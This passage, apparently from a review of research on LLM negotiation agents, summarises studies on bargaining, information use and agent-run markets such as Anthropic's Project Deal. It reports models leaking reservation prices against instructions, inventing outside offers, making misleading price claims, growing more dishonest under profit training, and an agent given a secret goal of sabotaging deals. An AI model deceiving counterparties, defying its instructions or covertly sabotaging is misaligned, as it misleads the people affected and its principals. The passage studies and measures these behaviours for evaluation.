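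An agent can also stay within its limit but reveal it to the other side. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on several small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early in the talks, although their instructions forbade it. One model invented an outside offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for human participants. These models are now old, and newer ones may reveal their limits less often. A builder can easily check for such leaks by searching an agent's messages for the limit it was given.

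*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured dishonesty more broadly by having pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each agent used one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In some trials both sides knew each other's reservation price, and in others only one did. They had up to six rounds, and in each round both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the price halfway between the two.

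Another language model rated how honest the better-informed agent had been about its reservation price. On the scale, 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant keeping quiet without lying, and 4 meant full openness. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one trial, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for its rice called $1.95 a "fair price".

The agents gained little from their misleading statements. Theory predicts that the side with more information should get more of the gain, but it got less than half with all five models. When only the seller was informed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 29% of the gain as seller, and the uninformed buyer took 70%. The uninformed side opened with an ambitious price, and the informed side moved towards it. The figures don't show what honest sellers would have earned, so the sellers might have done even worse without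 the misleading statements.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained agents to maximise their profit, which made the agents stronger bargainers but also more dishonest. Training buyers and sellers together favoured the sellers and reduced the two sides' combined profit. An operator that trains an agent on profit alone should therefore measure its honesty before and after training.

The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five models tested, and a model may be too lenient or too strict with statements that resemble its own. The tester knows the seller's true limit, so ordinary code can flag every message that states a different one, leaving the judge to assess only hints and implications. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) recommends keeping binding offers in a fixed format, separate from free text, partly because software can then calculate the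 results without interpreting the conversation.

A scripted seller can help show whether an agent lies only when lying could get it a better deal. The clock program ignores messages, so a false claim about a cheaper shop can't improve the agent's deal. If an agent makes such claims to the clock program as often as to a chatbot, it is probably lying out of habit, and instructions about when lying can help are unlikely to stop it.

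### When both sides are language models

Most experiments have two language models bargain with each other. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do with knowledge of the other side's priorities. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 trials of each condition.

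The agents' reasoning notes show that they understood the lists and referred to them early. But when only the seller had a list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The seller used its knowledge to please the buyer. When both had lists, their combined result rose by about 5%, and the buyer's share grew.

Cosentino and colleagues looked at each offer to see why. The agents often gave something away without asking for anything in return, and sellers did this more than buyers. For example, a seller that thinks the buyer cares most about quick delivery could trade by offering delivery ten days sooner for $1,000 more. If it offers quicker delivery at the same price, it has given something away.

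The first price either side mentioned also predicted the final deal far better than the agents' actual priorities did. In a further experiment, the researchers made agents name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Individual offers then looked more like trades, but the final deals were no more efficient.

The researchers ran the experiment with Qwen3 and repeated it with DeepSeek-R1, so the findings aren't limited to one company's model. But both models are older than the best ones in Zhang and colleagues' test. Another language model extracted the agents' beliefs from their notes, and those notes may not reflect what produced an offer. The results for buyers and sellers don't depend on the notes, so the finding that information didn't help the seller is more reliable than the explanation for it.

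Language models can reach good deals with each other but take longer than necessary. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible gain before accounting for losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the extra rounds wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gain.

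For a builder whose agent will meet a pricing program, such results are good evidence of the habits the agent brings to any negotiation, such as revealing its limit or giving things away for nothing. They don't reliably show how much money those habits will lose. A seller that captures 29% of the gain when bargaining with another model may be soft or may have met a tough buyer, and only testing against a common opponent can settle which. The same habit can also be harmless against one program and very costly against another. Opening at $40 instead of $20, for example, makes no difference with the clock seller but leads to a worse price from the copying one.

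*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, for example, distinguishes how much an operator really loses from delay from how patient the instructions tell the agent to be. The operator can change the instructed patience at no cost, and it affected the split more than anything else in the study, accounting for 90% of the variation that the researchers could explain. An agent told to act more patiently than its operator really is can sometimes hold out until another model concedes.

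Holding out doesn't make a clock program concede faster. Suppose the impatient projector buyer's instructions tell it to act as though it loses nothing by waiting. It waits until round 10 and gets $20.92, which is 89% of the best result against the straight-line seller but only 68% against the Conceder, from which it should have bought in round 2. A setting tuned on other language models therefore needs a second test against scripted sellers.

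### Whether the model or the instructions matter more

Most of these negotiations involved imaginary goods, and an agent might behave differently when the goods are real. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then traded for them on Slack without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

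Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without carrying out the trades. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the much stronger Opus 4.5. People with Opus agents made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

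People didn't notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. So an operator can't tell from its customers' satisfaction whether the agent representing them bargains well.

Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard. This had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price buyers paid. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview.

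The market was friendly. Its participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending the company's money, and aggressive tactics might work better among strangers. Both models came from Anthropic and differed greatly in size. Two leading models from rival companies might differ much less.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed with a more controlled market, in which employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away and agents traded on their behalf. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent could predict which of two books the owner would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

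*Agentic Interactions* describes an experimental market in which people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated for them. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. The researchers also matched the same agents with different counterparties. They found that who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as the information or code that the agents shared, and often more.

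The two sets of findings may be compatible. Telling an agent to be tough changes its tone, while a higher asking price or a greater willingness to wait changes its offers. In Project Deal, the asking price explained most of the gain that first seemed to come from aggression, and in the supply-chain study, the instruction that had a strong effect was about patience. Against a program that responds only to numbers and timing, an instruction can help only if it changes the agent's bids or when it makes them. A builder can check this by running two sets of instructions against the same scripted seller and comparing the bids.

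### Checking messages and remembering conduct

Some faults are easier to catch during a negotiation than to remove through training. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) placed a program between two agents to check every message against the rules of the negotiation before passing it on. With a fixed format for offers, both models they tried reached agreement in all 30 trials, and the checks made the results less variable.

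Without the format, the two models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of trials, so the whole improvement came from one negotiation in 30 for one model and two in 30 for the other. An earlier analysis had shown a much larger benefit, but the researchers then discovered that their software had missed some agreements. Anyone who tests agents should read a sample of the supposed failures before trying to fix them.

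Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction whose rules make it best for each bidder to bid exactly what the item is worth to it, whatever the others do. One model did so in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but bid the exact amount only once. Such auctions are useful tests because the tester knows the right bid without predicting what the other bidders will do. Checking message format would not have caught the second model's mistakes, because a slightly wrong bid is still a valid bid.

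An agent that meets the same counterparties again can also keep a record of how they behave. In Sarker and colleagues' games, a deal needed four votes out of five, and one of the five agents had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each game, the other four rated how much they trusted each of the other agents, and they carried only these ratings into the next game. They identified the saboteur within a few games.

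That alone did not reliably produce more deals. The scores raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the instructions explained how to use them in proposing and voting. A builder can apply the same idea to scripted sellers. The instructions can ask the agent to work out whether a seller copies concessions, and tell it to open low and make its whole concession in one step if the seller does.
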